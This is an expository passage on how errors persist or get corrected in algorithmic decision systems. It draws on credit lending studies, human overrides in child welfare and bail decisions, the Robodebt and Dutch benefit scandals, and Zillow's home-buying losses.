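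Companies may soon need such checks for user records generated by models. In *Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved recommenders by having them generate user histories and adding these to real records from Amazon and Yelp. To stop errors from growing, they kept a generated step only if the model still ranked at least one of the person's real choices highly.

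A system with perfect information about people's current tastes may change those tastes fastest, so better measurement of clicks wouldn't solve the problem that Jiang and colleagues describe. To notice such a change, a platform would have to ask people about more than what they want to click on next. Piccardi and colleagues did this with short surveys in the feed. Over the ten days, participants answered about 13 questions each on their feelings towards the other party.

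## Does a wrong credit decision correct itself?

A song ranked second still gets some clicks, but a rejected loan applicant produces no repayment record. A lender therefore tends to discover which loans it shouldn't have made, but not which rejected applicants it should have accepted. A bad credit record can also restrict a person's borrowing for years, and sometimes it helps cause the default it predicts.

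### What a bank learns from each mistake

Suppose a bank lends to any group whose estimated default rate is below 10%. Groups A and B both have a true rate of 8%, but the bank's first model estimates 12% for A and 4% for B. Each year the bank retrains the model, which moves a group's estimate halfway towards the default rate among that group's borrowers.

| Year | Estimate for A (no loans) | Estimate for B (loans) |
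|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 4% |
| 2 | 12% | 6% |
| 3 | 12% | 7% |
| 4 | 12% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 12% | 7.75% |

The gain is 0.5 for group B and 1 for group A. In the first year the two errors cancel, so the bank's average estimate is correct. By the fifth year its average estimate is 9.9%, so retraining on accurate records has made the bank too pessimistic.

The underestimate doesn't always disappear completely. If B's true rate were 14%, the estimate would rise from 4% to 9% and then to 11.5%, and the bank would then stop lending to the group. The estimate would stay 2.5 points too low, but the decision to stop lending would be right.

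Bad luck can also turn a correct estimate into a false rejection. If the bank makes 50 loans to a group with a true default rate of 8%, there is a 37% chance that at least five borrowers (10%) default. A bank that judged the group on that year alone would then stop lending to it. With 1,000 loans, the chance of a default rate of 10% or more is under 2%, so small groups are much more likely to be wrongly rejected this way.

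*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of persistent refusal "censoring". It can begin because the first model had too few examples from a group, because the group's records are noisier, or because conditions changed after training. A lender can also cause it by tightening its rules in hard times. In one simulation, a single temporary adjustment excluded a group permanently.

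In simulations of eight lending settings, retraining alone never ended the exclusion. In one setting, the lender approved 0.4% of the excluded group's applications, compared with 65.5% when the first model's data had no such gap. The lender could not see the problem in its own figures, because the model's AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy used for the hospital models, was 0.80 among approved applicants but only 0.68 among all applicants.

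### A lender that approved loans at random

To measure the bias directly, a lender has to approve some people it would normally refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and did this by approving 1,967 applications at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the normal way.

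These figures also allow a rough estimate of Monedo's false rejections. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of accepted applicants and 66% of all applicants go bad, then 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have gone bad and the other 16% to 27% would have repaid. Monedo would have lost money by accepting everyone it rejected, so the problem was to identify the good borrowers among them.

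Kozodoi and colleagues simulated how much a lender loses by learning only from the applicants it accepts. They ran 500 rounds of lending and retraining, and compared the lender's model with one that also learned from the outcomes of rejected applicants. The share of bad loans among accepted applicants was about six percentage points higher with the lender's model. Retraining removed some of the error as the lender's data grew, but its model never performed as well as the other one.

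The damage to testing was greater. When the simulated lender tested its model on past borrowers, it expected about 1% of its new loans to go bad, but the true figure was 21%. The model underestimated the risk of applicants in general because it had been trained on so few bad ones. A lender that makes loans based on such estimates at least discovers the error when borrowers default.

### Guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved

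Lenders often try to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called *reject inference*. In the two-group example, the bank might assume that 12% of group A would have defaulted, because its model predicts this. It would then retrain on this assumption and get 12% again. If it counted every rejected applicant as a defaulter, a common shortcut, its estimate for A would get even worse.

Reject inference can help only to the extent that accepted applicants reveal something about the rejected ones. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some researchers attribute any benefit to chance, while others report moderate gains.

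Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine methods on the randomly approved loans, and only four did better overall than ignoring rejected applicants. The table shows the share of bad loans if the lender accepts the 20% to 40% of applicants with the lowest predicted risk.

| How the lender treats rejected applicants in training | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 23.9% |
| Counts them all as bad | 31.4% |
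| Gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them | 23.5% |
| Uses the researchers' new method | 22.1% |

The new method deliberately labels only some of the rejected applicants. It first excludes those least like the accepted applicants, because any guess about them would be unreliable, and those most like the accepted applicants, because they add little. A simple model then labels only the remaining cases it is most confident about, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged dataset. The process stops when the results no longer improve. In the simulation, this recovered about a quarter of the six-point loss. Trying to remove all the bias made predictions worse, because the extra guesses were too noisy.

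Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants was more useful for testing models than for training them. The researchers gave each rejected applicant a random outcome, with the odds set by an earlier credit score, and averaged the results over many such draws. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. They calculated that better testing could raise profit by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent, by helping the lender choose how many applicants to accept, while better training could raise it by up to 2.1 cents. But if the earlier scores overstate one group's risk, the random outcomes will too, so this kind of test is unlikely to reveal that the group is being wrongly rejected.

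These methods all work best when the lender bases its decisions only on information in its records. Among applicants with the same recorded income, debts and so on, those it accepted should then repay about as often as those it rejected would have. If a loan officer also considered something unrecorded, the two groups may differ in ways the data can't show.

Statisticians can sometimes work around this with a *shadow variable*, a recorded fact that helps predict repayment but had no separate influence on the lender's decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in two credit datasets and found no usable ones. This is unsurprising, because a lender trying to predict repayment will already be using any fact that predicts it.

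### How a deteriorating model can look accurate

The methods that distort the data most can score best on standard tests. *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) simulated lenders that retrained their models over ten rounds, using three credit datasets. In one dataset, 22% of all applicants were defaulters. A lender that trained only on accepted applicants ended up with 17.1% defaulters in its training data. Another lender added the rejected applicants, labelled with its own model's predictions, and ended up with 26.8%.

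The lender that used its own predictions had the highest accuracy of the seven strategies in every test, although it never saw a rejected applicant's true outcome. A lender that saw every applicant's outcome was less accurate than one that learned only from accepted applicants. Scarone attributes this to real outcomes being more varied and so harder to learn. A lender that chose its strategy by accuracy would therefore pick the worst one and believe that its model was improving.

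Scarone also measured the quality of rejections, as the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted minus the share who would have repaid. If 60 of 100 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. When the lender approved all of the applicants its model rejected instead of none, accuracy fell by only 1.5%, while the quality of the model's rejections rose by 16%. A lender can't calculate this measure from its ordinary records. But in the simulations, approving 2% to 5% of the rejected applicants was enough to show how distorted the training data had become.

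### What exploration costs

The cost of exploration depends on whom the lender chooses. A bank that earns $100 on a good loan and loses $900 on a default breaks even at a 10% default rate, so a 10% cutoff makes sense. It loses an average of $20 on each loan to group A if the group's true default rate is 12%, and earns an average of $20 if the rate is 8%.

The bank needs about 400 loans to tell these two rates apart reasonably well. The test would cost about $8,000 if the model was right and earn about $8,000 if it was wrong, in which case the bank could go on lending to the group at a profit. Testing close to the cutoff is therefore cheap, at least for a group large enough to supply 400 borrowers.

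Choosing at random from all applicants is much more expensive. Monedo's 1,967 random approvals produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have. It can also be slow. Suppose a bank rejects 10,000 people a year, then approves 1% of them anyway, at random. If group A makes up 1% of the rejected, the bank will make about one of these loans a year to group A, so the 400 loans would take about 400 years.

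Chien and colleagues tried giving the applicants with the lowest scores the best chance of a random approval. In one setting, this raised approvals for the excluded group to 22.9%, compared with 14.9% when every rejected applicant had the same chance. But if the scores are right, the extra loans go to the people most likely to default. Some may take the offer as a sign that they can afford the loan, and a default will then damage their credit record. Random approval can also give two identical applicants different answers, which is hard to justify to the one refused.

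The alternative in the study is *recourse*, in which the lender tells rejected applicants what they must change to be approved. Those who make the change and reapply can then supply repayment data. When the changes actually improved people's ability to repay, 41.6% of the excluded group's applications succeeded, and adding random approvals raised this to 53.0%. Without the initial gap in the data, the figure would have been 58.6%.

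These results are probably optimistic, because every rejected applicant in the simulation followed the advice. Recourse also fails when the necessary change is impossible, and some changes raise the score without making repayment more likely.

### People with little credit history

A lender can also reject a good borrower because it knows too little about them. Suppose a woman's true default risk is 5%, and the average in her group is 15%. If she has a long credit history, the model might give her own record a weight of 80% and the group average 20%, which makes her estimated risk 7%. If her history is short (a *thin file*), the model might reverse the weights. Her estimated risk would then be 13%, and a lender with a 10% cutoff would reject her.

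In this example the model uses its information sensibly, so retraining won't help her. She needs a longer record, but she may need a loan to build one. Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly is Noise?* that widely used US credit scores are noisier for groups that lenders have traditionally underserved. The main cause was limited information in these groups' credit files, and the researchers conclude that more advanced prediction methods can't fix it. They estimate that making the scores equally precise for everyone would narrow disparities in the mortgage market.

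A single loan offer may be enough to break the cycle. Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) studied a bank in Paraguay that introduced a loan for people it couldn't assess by traditional methods. An algorithm decided eligibility by a strict cutoff, so the researchers could compare applicants just above and just below it. Those above it had a large and lasting increase in credit bureau enquiries, especially from finance companies and cooperatives. There was little sign that they left more debts unpaid, but their credit scores fell. The offer seems to have made them visible to other lenders, which might also accept applicants whom the first bank wrongly refused.

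### What happens after an unlucky downgrade

Measuring how a bad credit record affects a borrower requires cases in which the record changes but the person's finances don't. *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints* (Garmaise and Natividad, 2017) uses such cases from Peru. If a bank there held at least 20% of a person's debt and gave that person a poor rating, the person's other lenders had to lower their ratings to match. Many Peruvians owed money in both soles and dollars, so a change in the exchange rate could push a troubled loan from 19% of someone's debt to 21%. The other lenders then had to downgrade that person because of the exchange rate, but the rule didn't apply to someone whose troubled loan stayed just under 20%.

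The unlucky borrowers' ratings were clearly worse for about five months, although some of the difference may have lasted longer. Their borrowing didn't change in the first year, but it was more than 30% lower after two years and more than 35% lower after three. The ratings had mostly stopped differing by then, but lenders could still see the history. Lenders could also have worked out that the exchange rate had caused the downgrade, but they either didn't do so or didn't act on it.

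The downgraded borrowers tried to repair the damage. Among those who already had a loan in court collection, the downgrade raised by 12 percentage points the chance that they fully paid off at least one such loan within a year. But after three years, downgraded borrowers were 3.7 percentage points more likely to have left the consumer loan market, compared with an average exit rate of 15%. They also seemed slightly more likely to have a debt in court collection. Although the original downgrade was unrelated to their ability to pay, some of them now had real problems on their records.

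Garmaise and Natividad also looked at borrowers with the worst possible rating from every lender. A year later, their debt was 76% lower if their own difficulties had caused the rating, and an estimated 44% lower if the exchange rate alone had caused it. The rating by itself explains about 57% of the decline (44 divided by 76). The same calculation gives 25% after two years and 65% after three, so these figures are rough. Everyone in the study had at least one loan with a much worse rating than their others, and people with clean records might recover more easily.

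### Can a low score cause a default?

A US scoring rule provides a more direct test. When someone shops around for a loan, each lender checks their credit, and the score treats all checks within 14 days as one. A check on day 15 counts separately and lowers the score, although nothing else in the credit report differs. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) used this cutoff and found that counting an extra check lowered scores by five points on average. Defaults over the next two years rose by 3.2 percentage points among people who already had bad marks on their records, but didn't rise among people with clean records.

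Duarte and Fonseca estimate that for people with earlier bad marks, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and defaults is self-fulfilling. Suppose a score overstates such a borrower's risk by ten points. At 13%, the low score raises the true risk by 1.3 points. A lender that saw the outcomes and retrained would overstate the original risk by 1.3 points, and after another round by about 0.2. Each round leaves 13% of the previous error (a gain of 0.13), so this effect alone would let the error fade quickly. The error lasts much longer if the lender refuses the loan and never sees the outcome.

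How a scoring company would respond depends on how it judges its scores. Duarte and Fonseca show that a company has a reason to limit the defaults its scores cause if it wants accurate forecasts. But if it only wants to separate defaulters from everyone else, those defaults make the score look better. The harmful radiotherapy policy improved the AUC in the same way.

Other research suggests a much larger effect. Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* reproduces the summary of a study by Purnanandam and Wirth, who used a regulatory change to compare similar borrowers on an online lending site. A score one standard deviation higher reduced the default rate over the following year by 76%, which would lower a 10% default rate to 2.4%. The regulation changed in March 2020, as the pandemic began, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary times.

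Purnanandam and Wirth say that errors in credit bureau data are frequent and conclude that they impose large long-term costs on consumers. A borrower who finds such an error can dispute it with outside evidence, such as a bank statement. But if the low score has already led to a missed payment, the new bad mark is accurate and will stay on the record even if the dispute succeeds. The unlucky borrowers in Peru had nothing to dispute, since their lenders had applied the rules correctly.

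### When bad records expire

Most bad marks eventually disappear from credit reports. US credit bureaus remove one of the two common types of bankruptcy record after seven years and the other after ten. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, compared people with each type around the seven-year point. Removal immediately raised credit scores by nine points. Within three years it raised credit card limits by about half, or $1,328, and card debt by more than 40%.

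Removing a bad mark from US credit reports made almost no difference to people's work. The researchers could rule out an increase in employment of more than 0.4 percentage points, although many US employers check credit reports. They contrast this with Sweden, where Bos, Breza and Liberman found that removing records of default raised employment by about three percentage points and earnings by 7% over the next year. Late payment is much rarer in Sweden, so a bad mark there may be a stronger warning to an employer. In the United States, then, a wrong mark on a credit report seems to affect later borrowing far more than work.

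Briones (2025) found in *Credit Scars* that student loan defaults usually stay on US credit reports for the full seven years, because few borrowers successfully use the official programmes that can remove them sooner. When the record expires, borrowers' credit scores rise by about 15 points from an average of 555, and more of them take out mortgages, car loans and credit cards. An expiry date also limits how long a false record can last, even if nobody notices the mistake.

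Accurate records expire too. Dobbie and colleagues had data on bankruptcies that lenders could no longer see. People with a hidden bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than people with similar earlier credit scores who had never filed. The rate among people who had never filed was 19.3%. Removing the record therefore makes these borrowers look safer than they are. Lenders will gradually see the resulting defaults, but they can no longer tell which borrowers had been bankrupt.

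Lenders may then charge other borrowers more or reject them, because they can't tell who had a bad record. Suppose 100 people look identical except that 20 have a bad record. Those 20 have a 20% risk of default and the other 80 have a 5% risk. Once the records are gone, the lender sees 100 people with an average risk of 8%, and may charge the 80 more. If 50 of the 100 had bad records, the average would be 12.5%, and a bank with a 10% cutoff would turn everyone down, including the 50 with clean histories.

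Something similar happened in 2017, when US credit bureaus deleted public records other than bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that people whose records were deleted became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card after a year, and their card limits and card debt both rose by about 6%. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from those in parts of the market where the records had been common to those in parts where they had been rare.

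## When do people catch a system's errors?

A borrower can dispute a false entry in a credit report, and a judge can detain someone whom a risk tool would release. A human decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an *override*. Many organisations rely on overrides as their main protection against a system's mistakes. For an override to remove an error for good, four things have to happen:

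1. Someone notices that the recommendation may be wrong.
2. That person has, or can get, better information than the system used.
3. They have the authority to decide differently and are willing to use it.
4. The correction reaches the model or rule, so that the system doesn't repeat the mistake.

An error survives if any of the four steps fails. If each step independently succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed for only 41% of errors. An override that completes only the first three still helps the person concerned, but the system will make the same mistake with the next person.

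Police did not catch a facial recognition error before they arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for a bank fraud in North Dakota. The software had picked her out as a match, but she had never been to North Dakota and could prove that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Vagle (2026) points out in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that an investigation before the arrest would readily have uncovered this. Lipps spent five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges.

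*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, leads people to ignore a useful tool after they have seen it make mistakes. Too many overrides can be as harmful as too few. Suppose a system gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who overrides half of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones fixes 50 errors and makes 45 new ones. If the reviewer overrides 10% of the correct ones instead, the total rises from 100 errors to 140.

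### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the worker has usually seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. Some high scores come with a "mandatory" label, and the worker then needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

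For a time, a software fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. This created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what the workers had seen.

Workers often made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the underscored families that the county investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

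Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those labeled by mistake, compared with about 45% of all reports. The false labels therefore probably caused some unnecessary investigations, although these families may have been at higher risk than average.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers succeeded partly because they had access to the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. The workers had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and people hired later might rely on it more. But correcting individual cases did not repair the software. The tool displayed only a score, and the researchers think workers might have found the fault if they had seen the inputs. The workers might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the records.

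Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of decisions at the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points if the county had followed the tool alone, but it was nine points with workers making the decisions. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) attributes the smaller gap to the workers' overrides, but adds that the tool has made their decisions more complicated.

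A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that workers made fewer mistakes, because the county's records can't show which uninvestigated children came to harm. Hospital records can show some of this harm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used them in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in another US county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to choose which families to investigate, and for a random selection of families they could also consult a risk score.

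Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before. The teams didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest they paid more attention to family structure and recent changes at home, perhaps because the score saved them from searching through old records. The tool seems to have helped with the second step by improving the information people used.

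Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with scores also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They inferred this from the data because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm made the decisions alone.

### Judges who override

Overrides have worked less well in courts. In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory before bail decisions, with a presumption that judges would release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the presumption about two thirds of the time. Stevenson, who analysed more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that even the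 small initial effects faded as judges returned to their old habits.

The recommendations still made a difference in close cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. One explanation is that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

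Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for a recommended alternative to prison or jail. Those who barely qualified were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative, and they seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending.

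In some of these overrides, judges deliberately departed from the tool's goal. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants, and full compliance would have raised it by 15. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges were correcting an error depends on whether sentencing should aim only to prevent crime.

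Bail is a better test of judges' skill because the legal aim is narrower. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

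The researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. This requires knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is the selective labels problem again. Because the court assigned judges almost at random, the researchers could use evidence from the most lenient judges, who released nearly everyone with a given score, including people whom other judges would have detained.

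On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Both groups had the same reports and overrode at similar rates, but they used the extra information differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. A court would lose the contribution of its best judges if it banned overrides, but encouraging them would probably lead to more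 mistakes by the rest.

Experience may not help judges much, because they don't see what the people they detain would have done if released (the selective labels problem). Many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed also said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who wouldn't have. Public scrutiny can strengthen this asymmetry. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests changed little.

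The social workers had several advantages over the judges. In both child-welfare studies they could check the original records, and in the trial they discussed each case as a team. The bail judges generally decided from a short report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these advantages mattered most.

### When people learn a system's mistakes

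People can correct a system only if their own judgement stays independent of it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether it does. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The right answer was "more sad" exactly half the time, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

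The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. For each of 300 arrays, a new group of participants gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and then decided whether to change their own. Their initial answers gradually became more biased. The share that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% before they worked with the model to 50.7% in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last. There was no such rise when participants saw other people's answers instead.

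In this chain, a human bias of three percentage points became a model bias of 15 and then a human bias of 11. A second round that trained a new model on the second group's final answers would therefore have started with almost four times the original human bias. Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but this experiment covered only one round, and the bias can't grow beyond 50 points. Participants also worked with the model until the end, so the experiment didn't measure how long the bias would last without it.

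The model made the bias worse because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers used accurate labels and changed just enough of them to create a three-point bias, the model's bias was also three points. When they used random labels with the same bias, the model had little else to learn, so it called every array sad, the more common answer, just as the photo-tagging model labels everyone as a nurse. An accurate model, by contrast, improved people's judgement.

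People may also lose the skill they need to notice errors. In colonoscopy, AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Among examinations done without AI, the share that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before four centres introduced the software to 22.4% in the three months after.

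That is a large drop, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the season could explain some of the change. It also followed the doctors for only three months after the software arrived, so the drop could have been temporary.

A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

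| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise for inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors returned to about their original level once they no longer had the AI.

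For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so a fall of that size looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible. The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who expects to have the software next time may pay less attention than one who knows it is gone.

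### Three benefit scandals

People can usually appeal government decisions, but in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, appeals failed for years to stop systems that wrongly demanded money from people who had claimed benefits.

| | Michigan | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Software treated mismatched records or unanswered questions as fraud | "Robodebt" spread yearly income evenly over the year to calculate debts | Officials treated small mistakes as fraud and reclaimed the full childcare benefit |
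| People wrongly affected | About 40,000 | More than 400,000 | More than 40,000 parents |
| Early warning | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | Internal legal advice, December 2014 | National Ombudsman's report, August 2017 |
| Halt | Around September 2015 | November 2019 | Repayment rule, October 2019; risk model, 2020 |
| Time between them | About 5 months | Almost 5 years | 2 to 3 years |
| What forced the halt | Legal action | A federal court case | The press, parliament and a court ruling |

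The Michigan figure makes the state look quicker than it was, because the software had been running since October 2013 and people had complained before anyone sued.

Robodebt made a simple error when it averaged people's income over the whole year. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system divided the A$13,000 by the 26 fortnights in a year and treated A$500 as their income for every fortnight, including those when they had no work. It then calculated a debt for undeclared income. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies with employers, but under Robodebt the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

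Michigan's software also sometimes spread a person's earnings over weeks they hadn't worked. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer used, and flagged a lack of response as a sign of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount.

Human involvement in Michigan reduced the errors but far from eliminated them. The state later reviewed about 63,000 fraud findings from this period and reversed 85% of those the software had made alone and 44% of those in which a person had played some part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. A reviewer who sees only the same faulty records as the software has little chance of finding the mistake.

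From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks, and the model gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reported that the officials who checked a claim were not told why the model had selected it. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, could then have to repay tens of thousands of euros.

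Some of the people who decided appeals noticed the errors and had the authority to correct them, but their corrections applied only to individual cases. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard Australian benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that income averaging couldn't prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government didn't appeal and kept using averaging. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in federal court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, which left little for the court to decide. The government conceded that averaging couldn't prove a debt only in November 2019, in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

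For years, Dutch courts usually confirmed the error on appeal because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had upheld the rule that parents must repay everything. The Council changed its position in October 2019, after journalists and members of parliament exposed what was happening to families. A parliamentary inquiry published a damning report in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

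An agency that judges a system by its appeals will also underestimate the errors. Suppose it issues 1,000 false debts, and 50 people appeal and win. If it counts the other 950 as correct because nobody objected, it will conclude that the system is right 95% of the time, even though every debt was false. People may pay a false debt because they can't find their old payslips, can't afford a lawyer or assume the government must be right.

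### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam stopped a welfare-fraud system before it was in general use. The city had built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate for possible fraud or mistakes. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described the project in a 2025 joint investigation.

City officials looked for bias before the launch and found that the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. They adjusted the weights on the training data, which reduced the gap. In 2023 they tried the new version on real applications for three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project later that year.

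All four steps worked in Amsterdam, mainly because officials didn't wait for complaints. They measured false alarms for different groups, compared the model, Smart Check, with the existing process, and had the power to stop the pilot. A short pilot was also much easier to abandon than a programme like Robodebt, which the Australian government was counting on for large savings. After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to letting caseworkers decide whom to investigate. Caseworkers can be biased too, and Smart Check was trained on their past investigations.

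## When does competition correct errors?

A private firm's rivals may profit from its mistakes, whereas people who receive a false debt notice from a government agency can't switch to another agency. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses a whole group whose loans would have earned $20 each on average, as in the earlier lending example. If the group wants 5,000 loans a year, a rival can earn $100,000 a year by lending to them and use the money to undercut the first bank elsewhere. The first bank then has to change its rule or lose business, even if nobody appeals and neither bank cares about fairness.

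The same reasoning applies to an employer that turns away good workers, because a rival can hire them. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022) says economists typically assume that discrimination based on mistaken beliefs won't last, since employers gain by correcting those beliefs. The study's experiment casts some doubt on this assumption, because employers' responses to accurate information about the productivity of Black and White workers depended on their implicit biases.

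Even if firms respond sensibly to evidence, the argument needs four things to be true:

- The firm that makes the mistake bears the cost.
- Someone can see the mistake, for instance in the firm's accounts.
- Rivals make their mistakes on different cases.
- A rival can afford to try the people whom others refuse.

### Zillow's losses

Zillow, a US property website, bought and resold homes for about three and a half years, which required forecasting each home's sale price. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to get back (Zillow Group, 2021). The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

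Zillow paused its home purchases in mid-October, citing limited capacity, according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021). On 2 November it announced it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its workforce. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was by then trying to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion. The announcement came at most four months after the purchases behind the write-down, whereas Robodebt was halted almost five years after the first internal warning about it.

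The correction was fast because Zillow owned the overpriced homes and had to sell them. An offer that was too low would not have caused a recorded loss, since the owner would have sold to someone else. Such a business can also lose money when its forecasts are right on average, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. If half the offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, and owners accept 30% of the high offers but 10% of the low ones, the buyer overpays by an average of $10,000 per home it buys.

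Losses ended Zillow's bad purchases but did not improve its forecasts. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected.

### When applicants bear the cost

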